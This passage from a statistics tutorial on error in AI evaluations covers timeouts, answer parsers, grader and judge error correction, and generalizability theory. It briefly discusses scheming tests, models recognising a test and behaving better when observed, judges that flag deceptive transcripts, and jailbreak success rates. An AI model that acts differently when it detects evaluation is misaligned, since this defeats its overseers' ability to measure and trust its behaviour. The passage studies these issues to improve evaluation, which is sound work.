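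Researchers who run these tests reply that they don't need a representative sample to show that a behavior can occur. If a developer claims that its model always follows a written policy, one clear violation refutes the claim, even in a contrived scenario. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a single case may be a fluke, just as a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may have made an honest mistake. They also reject the argument that the possible harm justifies accepting weaker evidence.

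As with red-teaming, a reproducible failure shows what can happen but not how often. A developer may reasonably take precautions on weak evidence when the potential harm is great, but the size of the harm is not evidence of how often the model would misbehave.

Leading scenarios also make it harder to correct for evaluation awareness. Pressure in the story can push the misbehaviour rate above its level in deployment, but the story's artificial details can also help the model recognise the test and behave better, so a reported rate of 5% could be too high or too low. The error budget should list the unrepresentative pressure as coverage error and the effect of recognition as measurement error. The evaluator can estimate the coverage error by running the same scenario without the pressure. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest keeping the conflict between instructions but making the story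 harmless, for example by asking the model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often over desserts, the original result is weak evidence of scheming.

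## Handling failed runs, answer extraction and infrastructure faults

A test run can fail or be recorded wrongly even if the model behaves exactly as it would in ordinary use. The request may never reach the model, or the model may refuse, run out of time or hit a length limit mid-sentence. The program that reads the answer, called a parser or extractor, may pick out the wrong part of the response, and a retry may record the same run twice.

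In survey terms, a run without a usable response causes nonresponse error, and a misread answer causes processing error, as a data-entry mistake would.

### Three scores from one set of runs

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks once each. It passes 540, fails 360 and runs out of time on 100.

| Rule for the timeouts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 540/1,000 | 54% |
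| Drop them | 540/900 | 60% |
| Assume that all of them would have passed | 640/1,000 | 64% |

If the time limit is part of the estimand, as when a company allows its coding assistant an hour per bug, the timeouts are failures and 54% is the right score. The grader should still check whatever the agent left behind. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks as Software* that 11.8% of graded timeouts on Terminal-Bench passed. The same rate here would raise the 54% to about 55%. If the estimand has no time limit, the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 64%, and the evaluator should rerun the 100 tasks with more time.

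Dropping unfinished runs is safe only when the cause is unrelated to the task or the model, such as when a power cut stops a random tenth of the runs. Otherwise, dropping them causes nonresponse bias, which follows the same formula as coverage bias, with missing runs in place of missing tasks. Suppose 10% of runs time out and 60% of the rest pass. If 20% of the timeouts would have passed with more time, the true pass rate is 56%, and dropping the timeouts overstates it by 0.1 × (60 − 20) = 4 percentage points.

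Hard tasks usually time out more often, so the tasks that finish are easier on average than the full set. Suppose the 1,000 tasks consist of 500 easy ones, with 400 passes and 10 timeouts, and 500 hard ones, with 140 passes and 90 timeouts. The model passes 82% of the easy tasks it finishes, 34% of the hard ones, and 60% overall. Weighting the two groups equally, as in the full set, lowers the overall score to 58%. Even 58% is probably too high, because the tasks that time out are likely to be the hardest in each group.

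The bias also differs between models. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark for formatting errors, excludes responses that reach the length limit. This removed about 12–13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses but none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A fault that affects both systems distorts a comparison less. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the same five Terminal-Bench tests timed out for both agents, and counting them as failures did not change the difference between the agents.

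The size of the problem depends on how many responses go missing. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes responses without a readable answer, but these were only 0.1% of the total, so the exclusion hardly matters. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and found a case where dropping unreadable answers raised a score from 0.2% to 100%.

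Evaluators sometimes drop whole tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model scores 75% on 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%.

Refusals need their own scoring rule because including or excluding them changes the estimand. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to 40 of the other 50. Its rate of harmful answers is 4% across all requests but 80% across those it doesn't refuse. In a capability test, a refusal counts as a failure if the aim is to measure what an ordinary user would get. A skilled user might get past the refusal, so a test of the most a model can do should include it in the uncertainty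 range for elicitation.

### Agent failures and infrastructure failures

To replace only the runs that failed for reasons outside the agent, an evaluator must find out why each run failed. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, reports these causes in unusually complete detail. To fill 768 places in its main results, it replaced 215 runs that ended in failed connections to a model, 108 that the infrastructure cancelled and 18 that hit other infrastructure errors. It counted wrong output, timeouts and running out of memory against the agent.

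Running out of memory isn't always the agent's fault. Buchanan and colleagues found limits in Terminal-Bench 2.0 so tight that a correct solution could fail. In the repaired version, they gave such tasks at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and the test program needed. The Chinese developer Z.ai had earlier made its own repairs, which included installing a software package whose absence had crashed the agent. Z.ai reports that the repairs to the task environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Buchanan and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Anthropic that infrastructure settings alone can shift scores on agentic coding tests.

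Infrastructure faults can also inflate a score. In one Terminal-Bench task, a broken environment left the test program without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted bad output. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

Even on the repaired benchmark, Buchanan and colleagues set aside about 27% of the trials because of infrastructure errors such as crashes and lost connections. Timeouts made up more than half of the remaining failures, ranging from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 mostly disappeared, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. Most of each gap had come from the slower harness running out of time. A slow server during the test could also cause timeouts, so the evaluator should record response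 times as well as the time limit.

Selective reruns also bias the score. Suppose an evaluator mistakes 100 genuine failures in 1,000 runs for infrastructure faults and reruns them. If 30 then pass, the score rises by 3 percentage points because the rerun tasks got an extra attempt. *Accelerate Bench* avoids part of this problem by using completion time and status, never scores, to choose which runs count.

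### Misread answers

A parser can fail even when the model's answer is complete and correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) used three parsers to score the same saved set of answers to school mathematics problems from a small model, Qwen3-8B. The score was 90.4% when the parser took the last number in each response, 87.9% when it required a number after a set marker, and 54.6% under a third rule.

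*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic methods of extracting answers with people who read the responses and identified the intended answers. Agreement was lowest when the models reasoned freely before answering. In that condition, eight small models averaged 57.6% accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions when pattern matching extracted the answers, and 65.8% when a language model trained for extraction did. Requiring a fixed answer format almost closed the gap between the two methods (57.7% against 58.3%) but also removed most of the benefit of reasoning.

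Answer-extraction errors affect stronger models too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test based on linguistics olympiad problems, a better parser raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0, while runs that had already followed the format kept the same scores. Large errors are uncommon, though. Among the affected models, Berriche and colleagues found a median gap between parsers of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7.

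### Cut-off responses that look like prompt sensitivity

Cut-off responses are hardest to notice when the score looks plausible. In another of Verma's experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (words or word fragments), 51.6% with a limit of 256, and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024. The first score is obviously suspect, but the second could pass for a mediocre model's result, even though 59% of the responses at that limit were incomplete.

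Prompt wording can also affect whether a response is cut off. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* describes an MMLU experiment by Messing in which four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its responses broke off early. Messing excluded that wording because it changed the answer format. Scoring the incomplete responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

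One faulty variant can inflate the measured spread between prompt wordings. In an invented example, four wordings score 84%, 84%, 85% and 85%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Adding a fifth that scores 50% because some responses were cut off raises the standard deviation to 15 points. An evaluator might then conclude that the model is highly sensitive to wording and run more variants, when a higher output limit would have removed most of the difference. The evaluator can check by rerunning the fifth wording with a higher limit and a parser that accepts other answer formats. If its score rises to match the others, the pipeline caused the gap, but any gap that remains is an effect of the prompt.

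Sometimes a single setting causes the fault. Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark's settings stopped the model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so it returned no answer. Correcting the settings raised its score by 85.9 points.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same score

The same prompt often produces different responses even at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable next token. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. That order can change with the type and number of processors and with the number of requests handled together (the batch size).

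*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two leading candidates for the next word were "know" and "have". In one run, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, but in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After such a switch, the two responses can follow different lines of reasoning.

The researchers tested four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the usual 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the setups. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.0 point. A 32-bit format almost eliminated the variation but doubles the memory and time needed.

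Repeated sampling also reduces variation across setups. With a temperature above zero and 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation across setups on AIME fell below 1 point for all four models. Rerunning at temperature zero on the same machine may not help, because it can repeat the same rounding errors.

Agents have more opportunities to diverge between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, testing each setup ten times. The gap between a setup's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. An error budget should include this run-to-run variation in the within-item variance. If the evaluator has already estimated that variance from repeated runs, a separate entry for rounding would count the effect of rounding twice.

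### Why evaluators report different scores

All these details can differ between two organisations that test the same model on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies the company that hosts the model as the largest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond and found differences between hosts for every model. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or incomplete responses, or imposed lower length limits than they advertised. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so a model scored the same at all three levels.

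Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in that comparison, which is appropriate for measuring how reliable each host is. For the scores on its public site, it tries to resolve every error first, because those scores are meant to describe the models.

The software used to connect to a model can affect its score as much as the host does. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and a widely used standard one. Scaffold updates can also change the result, even when nobody has chosen a new setup. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with an earlier version of OpenAI's Codex software than with a later one.

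The software that runs the model can also change alignment scores. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only that software moved the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 points.

Different organisations can get similar scores on the same benchmark. Epoch AI found that developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond matched those from independent runs, even though the prompts differed. But that test is short and simple to run. On an agent benchmark, a 5-point difference between two organisations' scores doesn't necessarily mean that the models or their abilities changed.

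### Auditing the path from response to score

An evaluator can find most of these faults with five checks:

1. Log every run, including its settings, start and end times, reason for stopping and any retries. The log reveals missing runs, duplicates and differences in timeout rates between models.
2. Set the exclusion and rerun rules before seeing the scores. A later change then shows up as a departure from the plan. *CleanScore* (2026) logged such a change after two models had hit the length limit on 41% and 30% of mathematics problems. It reran them with a higher limit and reported the new results beside the original ones. The conclusion stayed the same.
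3. Read a random sample of transcripts from passes as well as failures. Failures may reveal crashes and misread answers, while passes may reveal lucky guesses, shortcuts or a broken test. *AgentLens* classed 10.7% of passing programming runs as "Lucky Passes", with problems such as blind retries or missing checks.
4. Send known answers through the whole pipeline. If a correct solution fails, the environment, parser or grader has a fault, and if an empty or wrong one passes, the test is too lenient. Buchanan and colleagues relied on reference solutions to find tasks that had broken since release, because AI auditors often disagreed about them.
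5. Recompute the score from the raw outputs with separately written software. Since the responses stay fixed, any difference must come from extraction, grading, exclusions or arithmetic.

The third check can also correct the score. Suppose the evaluator of the 1,000 runs counts timeouts as failures, then reads 50 of the 540 passes and 50 of the 460 failures. The spreadsheet has the wrong result for two of the passes and five of the failures. The corrected number of passes is 540 × 0.96 + 460 × 0.10, or about 564, so the score rises from 54% to 56.4%. If the evaluator had read only the failures, the score would have risen to 58.6%. The correction has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so 100 transcripts are enough to detect a serious fault but not to measure a small one. The next step is to estimate how often the grader is wrong about responses that reached it intact.

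## Measuring and correcting grader error

A grader can still be wrong about a complete, correctly extracted response. Each of the four kinds of grader has its own typical faults.

| Grader | Typical faults | Effect on a pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Wrong answers and ambiguous questions | Usually lowers it |
| Test program | Checks that miss faults, or that demand details the task never mentioned | Missed faults raise it and hidden demands lower it |
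| People | Slips, and different readings of the same rules | Either direction |
| Judge | Preferences for a style or position, and leniency towards wrong answers | Either direction |

Two error rates are enough to describe what any of these faults does to a score. Let $\pi$ be the true share of responses with some property, such as breaking a policy. The grader's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of those responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of all other responses that it flags by mistake. Adding the correct flags to the mistaken ones gives the observed rate:

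$$\text{observed} = s\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (s-f)\pi$$

Subtracting $f$ and dividing by $s-f$ recovers the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed} - f}{s - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. It works only if $s$ is greater than $f$, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the two rates are equal, the grader flags good and bad responses equally often, so its flags can't help distinguish them.

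Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected rate is too high when $\pi$ is below $f/(f + 1 - s)$ and too low when $\pi$ is above it. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, this threshold is 75%, so the judge would overstate the accuracy of a model that is right half the time and understate that of a model that is right 90% of the time.

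### A rare behaviour

False positives matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge with sensitivity $s$ = 90% and false-positive rate $f$ = 2% flags 29 of 1,000 transcripts (2.9%) for deception. The corrected rate is (2.9 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 1.0%. Only about nine of the 29 flags are correct, and the other 20 come from honest transcripts.

The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because people have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from labelled examples. With $n$ transcripts, $m_0$ labelled negatives (honest transcripts) and $m_1$ labelled positives (deceptive ones), Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

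$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{\text{observed}(1-\text{observed})}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \pi^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

| What the evaluator has | Contribution to the standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 transcripts | 0.6 points |
| 200 labelled negatives, for estimating $f$ | 1.1 points |
| 50 labelled positives, for estimating $s$ | 0.05 points |
| All three combined | 1.3 points |

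The estimate of 2% for $f$ comes from four mistakes in 200 labelled negatives, which is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 0.8% to 5.0%. An $f$ of 2.9% would account for every flag, so the evaluator can't rule out a true rate of zero. Ten times as many labelled negatives would lower the total error to 0.7 points, while ten times as many transcripts would lower it only to 1.1.

It takes less work to have people read the 29 flagged transcripts and count the real cases, which removes $f$ from the calculation. If they confirm nine, dividing 0.9% by the 90% sensitivity gives 1.0% again, now with a standard error of about 0.3 points. The result then depends on $s$, which is hard to estimate for a rare behaviour because a random sample contains few examples. Evaluators can write artificial examples instead, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

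*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and misclassified 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. The researchers resampled the papers and both error rates thousands of times, so their intervals include the uncertainty from having few labels. They had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

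### Faulty answer keys

Mistakes in an answer key mostly lower $s$, because some correct answers fail to match the key. If the key is wrong on 10% of items and wrong answers almost never match it by chance, $s$ is 90% and $f$ is close to zero. A model that answers 80% of items correctly then scores 72%, and one that answers 20% correctly scores 18%. The stronger model loses more points, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 54.

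*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) reports on checks of samples from fifteen older benchmarks. About 5% of GSM8K and up to 30% of the items in reading tests were faulty, often because a question had more acceptable answers than the key listed. On most of the benchmarks, these faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The researchers read only the questions that at least one of several models got "wrong", so they would have missed any faulty key that all the models matched.

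Expert-written tests have the same problem. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, needs specialists to check it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

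The repaired version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set. The "cautious" allowance was about a quarter of that. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models show significantly greater mathematical ability on the new version, as one would expect if the old key had been rejecting correct answers.

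### Test programs and the people who merge code

Test programs sometimes reject working solutions or accept incomplete ones. OpenAI found both problems in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where some tests required unstated details and others barely checked the requested feature. An AI-assisted review with a final human decision put the share of broken tasks at 27.4%, while a separate review by software engineers put it at 34.1%. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which were chosen as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks by the engineers and 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

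A weak check can reward an agent for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks and found faults in how seven of them graded task success. Some tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses passed those tasks and scored 38% on the airline section, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated success by 31 points because its randomly generated inputs missed many errors.

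Repeating the grading wouldn't reveal any of these faults, because a consistent rule can give the same wrong grade every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that benchmarks like τ-bench apply one fixed rule, so there is no second grader to disagree with it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with human decisions. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, which were attempts by five models at 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. On average, the share they would have merged was 35 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

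The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which narrowed the gap to 24 points. This is in effect the correction formula with $s$ = 68% and $f$ = 0, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. The 68% is uncertain by about 7 points because it comes from 47 reviews, and METR's intervals don't include that uncertainty.

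How much of the 24 points is grader error depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If it is meant to estimate how often a model fixes the reported bug, the test program is wrong when it passes work that leaves the bug in place, but not when it passes work that a maintainer rejects for poor style. If it is meant to estimate how often a maintainer would accept the work, both are errors. Human contributors also usually revise their work after feedback, which the models had no chance to do.

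### Five safety scorers on the same responses

Swapping one judge for another changes the score because judges make different mistakes and often follow different definitions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured the combined effect in the five-benchmark study described earlier. They used each of the five scorers (a judge model with its instructions and scoring rule) to grade the 13 models' responses to all five prompt sets, which gave 25 versions of the test.

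The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 across scorers with the prompts fixed, and 0.099 across prompt sets with the scorer fixed. Scorers had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. The difference was smaller for ordinary chat models than for models altered to stop them refusing or fine-tuned for a specialist field. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive" because the sample is small.

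The widest gap was the one already described, between 97% and 12% unsafe on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts. The 97% came from the benchmark's own scorer, which also marked nearly everything unsafe on the other benchmarks' prompts, so the problem is in the scorer. The researchers excluded that scorer when they ranked the models.

Even among the other four scorers, the choice of scorer and prompts changed some rankings considerably. Gemma-2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two of the altered models always ranked among the four least safe. In the middle, a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places, and two other specialist models moved across six. These benchmarks can therefore reliably separate very safe models from very unsafe ones, but not two models in the middle.

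The scorers disagreed most on borderline responses, such as a refusal that goes on to explain the topic, or a general account of how data breaches expose private information. The definitions conflict on these cases, so a more accurate judge wouldn't settle them. The 0.155 therefore includes both specification error and grader error.

### Whether a judge repeats its verdicts

Some of a judge's error is random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same task. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 76% of the tasks. Rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, and setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency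 without removing it.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary grading. The judges are older models, and Yagubyan deliberately paired responses of similar quality, where choosing at random may be reasonable. On at least half of the tasks, each judge gave the same verdict in at least 94% of its trials.

A majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 with 95% probability. But voting reduces only the random part of grader error. If a judge is biased toward longer answers, that bias will affect all 11 votes.

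The consistent part of grader error can be large in jailbreak tests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2025 finding by Sicheng Zhu and colleagues that judges overestimated the success rate of attacks by factors of three to four, depending on the model under attack. If 10% of attacks truly succeed and the judge's sensitivity is 90%, a threefold overestimate means the judge counts 23% of failed attacks as successes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also cite evidence that an apology at the start of a response can shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%.

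### Reusing a judge's error rates

Labelling is expensive, so evaluators may want to estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them to correct other models' scores. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is right or wrong, even when the new model is right much more or less often than the original.

But a judge may find one model's mistakes harder to spot than another's. Suppose $s-f$ is only 0.3, and the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers is 3 percentage points higher for model B than for model A. If both models are right half the time, B's observed score is 1.5 points higher. Correcting both scores with A's error rates increases B's lead to 5 points.

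*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case on biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, $s-f$ was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's, and the interval for the second included zero. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating $s-f$ separately for each model and reporting it with the corrected scores. If $s-f$ is close to zero, no correction can make the result reliable.

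### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator who can label some of the actual test responses doesn't need to assume anything about the judge's error rates. In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades all $N$ responses, people label a random subset of $n$, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the two:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average over all } N + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) over the } n \text{ labelled}$$

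*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* explains that survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. They use it when they have a cheap, imperfect measure for everyone and an accurate one for a few.

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 responses. In a random sample of 400 of them, the judge accepts 71% and people accept 64%, so the correction is −7 points and the corrected estimate is 63%. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of the sample, the standard error is about 1.9 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.4 points, so using the judge's grades reduces the error as much as adding more than 200 human labels would.

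The subset must be random because the correction has to represent all the responses. If reviewers labelled only long responses, where the judge is too generous by 15 points, the estimate would be 55%, and labelling more of them would only make the evaluator more confident in that biased estimate. This is why the method didn't remove the bias from the skewed PRISM samples described earlier. Reviewers can still oversample some kinds of response if the evaluator applies inverse-probability weights to the differences.

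A judge whose grades don't predict the human grades can make the estimate noisier than using human labels alone. Refined versions of the method therefore multiply the judge's contribution by a factor, estimated from the labelled subset, that falls towards zero for such a judge.

### How many labels people need to provide

The number of labels depends on how well the judge predicts people's verdicts. Let $n^*$ be the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a judge, and $\rho$ the correlation between the judge-based prediction and the human labels. Rearranging a formula from Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives:

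$$n = \frac{(1-\rho^2)N}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

With $n^*$ = 200 and $\rho^2$ = 0.7, people need to label about 65 of 2,000 responses. However many responses the judge grades, people still need to label at least $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here. The evaluator needs a small pilot study to estimate $\rho^2$, and if that estimate is too high, the main study will have too few labels.

Judges save much less human labelling when the behaviour is rare. For the deception judge above (90% sensitivity, 2% false-positive rate), $\rho^2$ is only about 0.28, because most of its flags are false. Even if the judge scored unlimited transcripts, people would still have to label 72% as many as they would without it.

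It helps to label more of the responses on which the judge predicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, $\rho^2$ is 0.8 for one half of the responses and 0.3 for the other. The best split takes 33 labels from the first half and 61 from the second, while a badly chosen split needs 195 in total for the same precision. The best split usually saves little over sampling both groups at the same rate, at most about 13% in Kim's comparisons.

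### Why agreement figures can mislead

Evaluators often report that a judge agrees with people, then use its grades alone without correcting the score. High agreement proves very little when the behaviour is rare. The deception judge agrees with the true labels on 98% of transcripts, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99%.

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance, but it depends on how common deception is. The deception judge has a kappa of 0.46 when 1% of transcripts are deceptive and 0.88 when half are, although its error rates are the same. An evaluator who validated the judge on a balanced set would report a kappa of 0.88 and then rely on that figure for transcripts that are rarely deceptive, where the lower one applies.

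Statistics that need no human labels can be even less informative. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. The answers were artificial, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers varied. In simulations, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 even though the judge's error rate stayed the same.

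The two error rates were far more useful. The judge credited 10.4% of the points that answers left out but rejected only 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines caused 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five lines might remove nearly a third of the errors.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether an LLM judge's ratings are stable before checking whether they agree with people's. They add typos, line breaks or synonyms to the judge's instructions and see whether its ratings change. This is a sensible first test, but Zhu objects to their rule that a reliability below 0.7 shows a model is unfit to judge, because reliability also depends on how varied the responses are.

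### What a panel of judges can fix

Using several judges reduces the errors specific to each one. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers independently, a majority vote accepts only 2.8%. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from persuasive wrong answers that fool all three judges, and the remaining errors are independent, the majority accepts about 8.1%. That is only slightly better than a single judge, and the judges' close agreement makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

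Judges from the same company are especially likely to share such errors. *Measurement Without Validity* warns that shared biases can make a pipeline built from one company's models look more valid than it is. Choosing judges from different companies may help, but only human labels can show whether it did.

### When people disagree about the right label

So far we have treated the human labels as correct. If reviewers make mistakes, the judge's estimated error rates will be wrong too. Suppose reviewers catch all ten deceptive transcripts in 1,000 but also mislabel 2% of the honest ones. They will label about 30 transcripts as deceptive, of which about 20 are honest. If their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, a judge with a true sensitivity of 90% would appear to catch only 32% of the deception.

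Adding reviewers can fix this if the errors are slips. A majority vote among three independent reviewers cuts the number of honest transcripts wrongly labelled deceptive from 20 to about one. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task and sent disagreements for further investigation.

Sometimes, though, people disagree because the question has no agreed answer. The maintainers who rejected almost a third of the already merged changes rated most of those changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. Projects may differ on the remaining details, so the rejections weren't necessarily mistakes. The evaluator then has to choose an estimand, and there are two natural candidates.

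The violation rate can be defined by the average reviewer's verdict or by the majority verdict. A response that 60% of reviewers would reject counts as 0.6 under the first definition and as 1 under the second. If a tenth of the responses are like this and no reviewer would reject the rest, the violation rate is 6% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

The choice between estimating the average verdict and the majority verdict also affects how to assign the labelling work. To estimate the average verdict, one randomly chosen reviewer per response is enough, because differences between reviewers add variance but no bias. With a fixed number of labels, labelling more responses gives a more precise estimate than getting second opinions, although the evaluator should still double-label some responses to measure disagreement. To estimate the majority verdict, each response needs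 several reviewers, because a single reviewer will often be in the minority when reviewers disagree.

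## Estimating several sources of variance from one pilot study

Items, prompts, scaffolds and judges all add variance to a score, and an evaluator who studies them one at a time can't easily tell which deserves more effort. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates them together. It asks how well a score obtained under one set of conditions represents the scores that other, equally acceptable conditions would have given. The work has two stages:

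- In a generalizability study (G-study), the evaluator varies several conditions at once in a small pilot and estimates a variance component for each.
- In a decision study (D-study), the evaluator uses those components to predict the error of other designs before paying for them.

The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows why consistency under one setup isn't enough to establish reliability. In its simulated data, three models rated 120 requests written by language learners. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74 when differences between prompts and models were also counted as error.

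### Running the pilot

The pilot has to cross the conditions, which means combining every item with every prompt and every judge. Suppose an evaluator takes 50 items, three prompts and four judges, and collects two pass/fail scores for each combination, or 1,200 in all. To keep the mathematics simple, assume that each score comes from a fresh run of the tested model. A simplified mixed model then describes each score as a sum:

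$$y = \mu + \text{item} + \text{prompt} + \text{judge} + (\text{item} \times \text{judge}) + \text{residual}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The item term is how much easier or harder an item is than average, and the prompt term is how much a prompt raises or lowers scores in general. The judge term is a judge's general leniency. The item×judge term is a judge's extra leniency or strictness on a particular item, as when a usually strict judge accepts one vague refusal. The residual is everything else, including chance differences between runs. We use the pilot to estimate the variance of each term.

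For the judge component, suppose the four judges pass 73%, 76%, 79% and 84% of the outputs. The variance of these pass rates is 22 squared percentage points. In a pilot of this size, the item×judge and residual terms would produce a variance of about 6 squared points even if all the judges were equally lenient. Subtracting that leaves about 16 squared points, or 0.0016 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the judges' general leniency has a standard deviation of about 4 points.

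The R package lme4 can estimate all the components at once with `lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|item) + (1|prompt) + (1|judge) + (1|item:judge), data = pilot)`.

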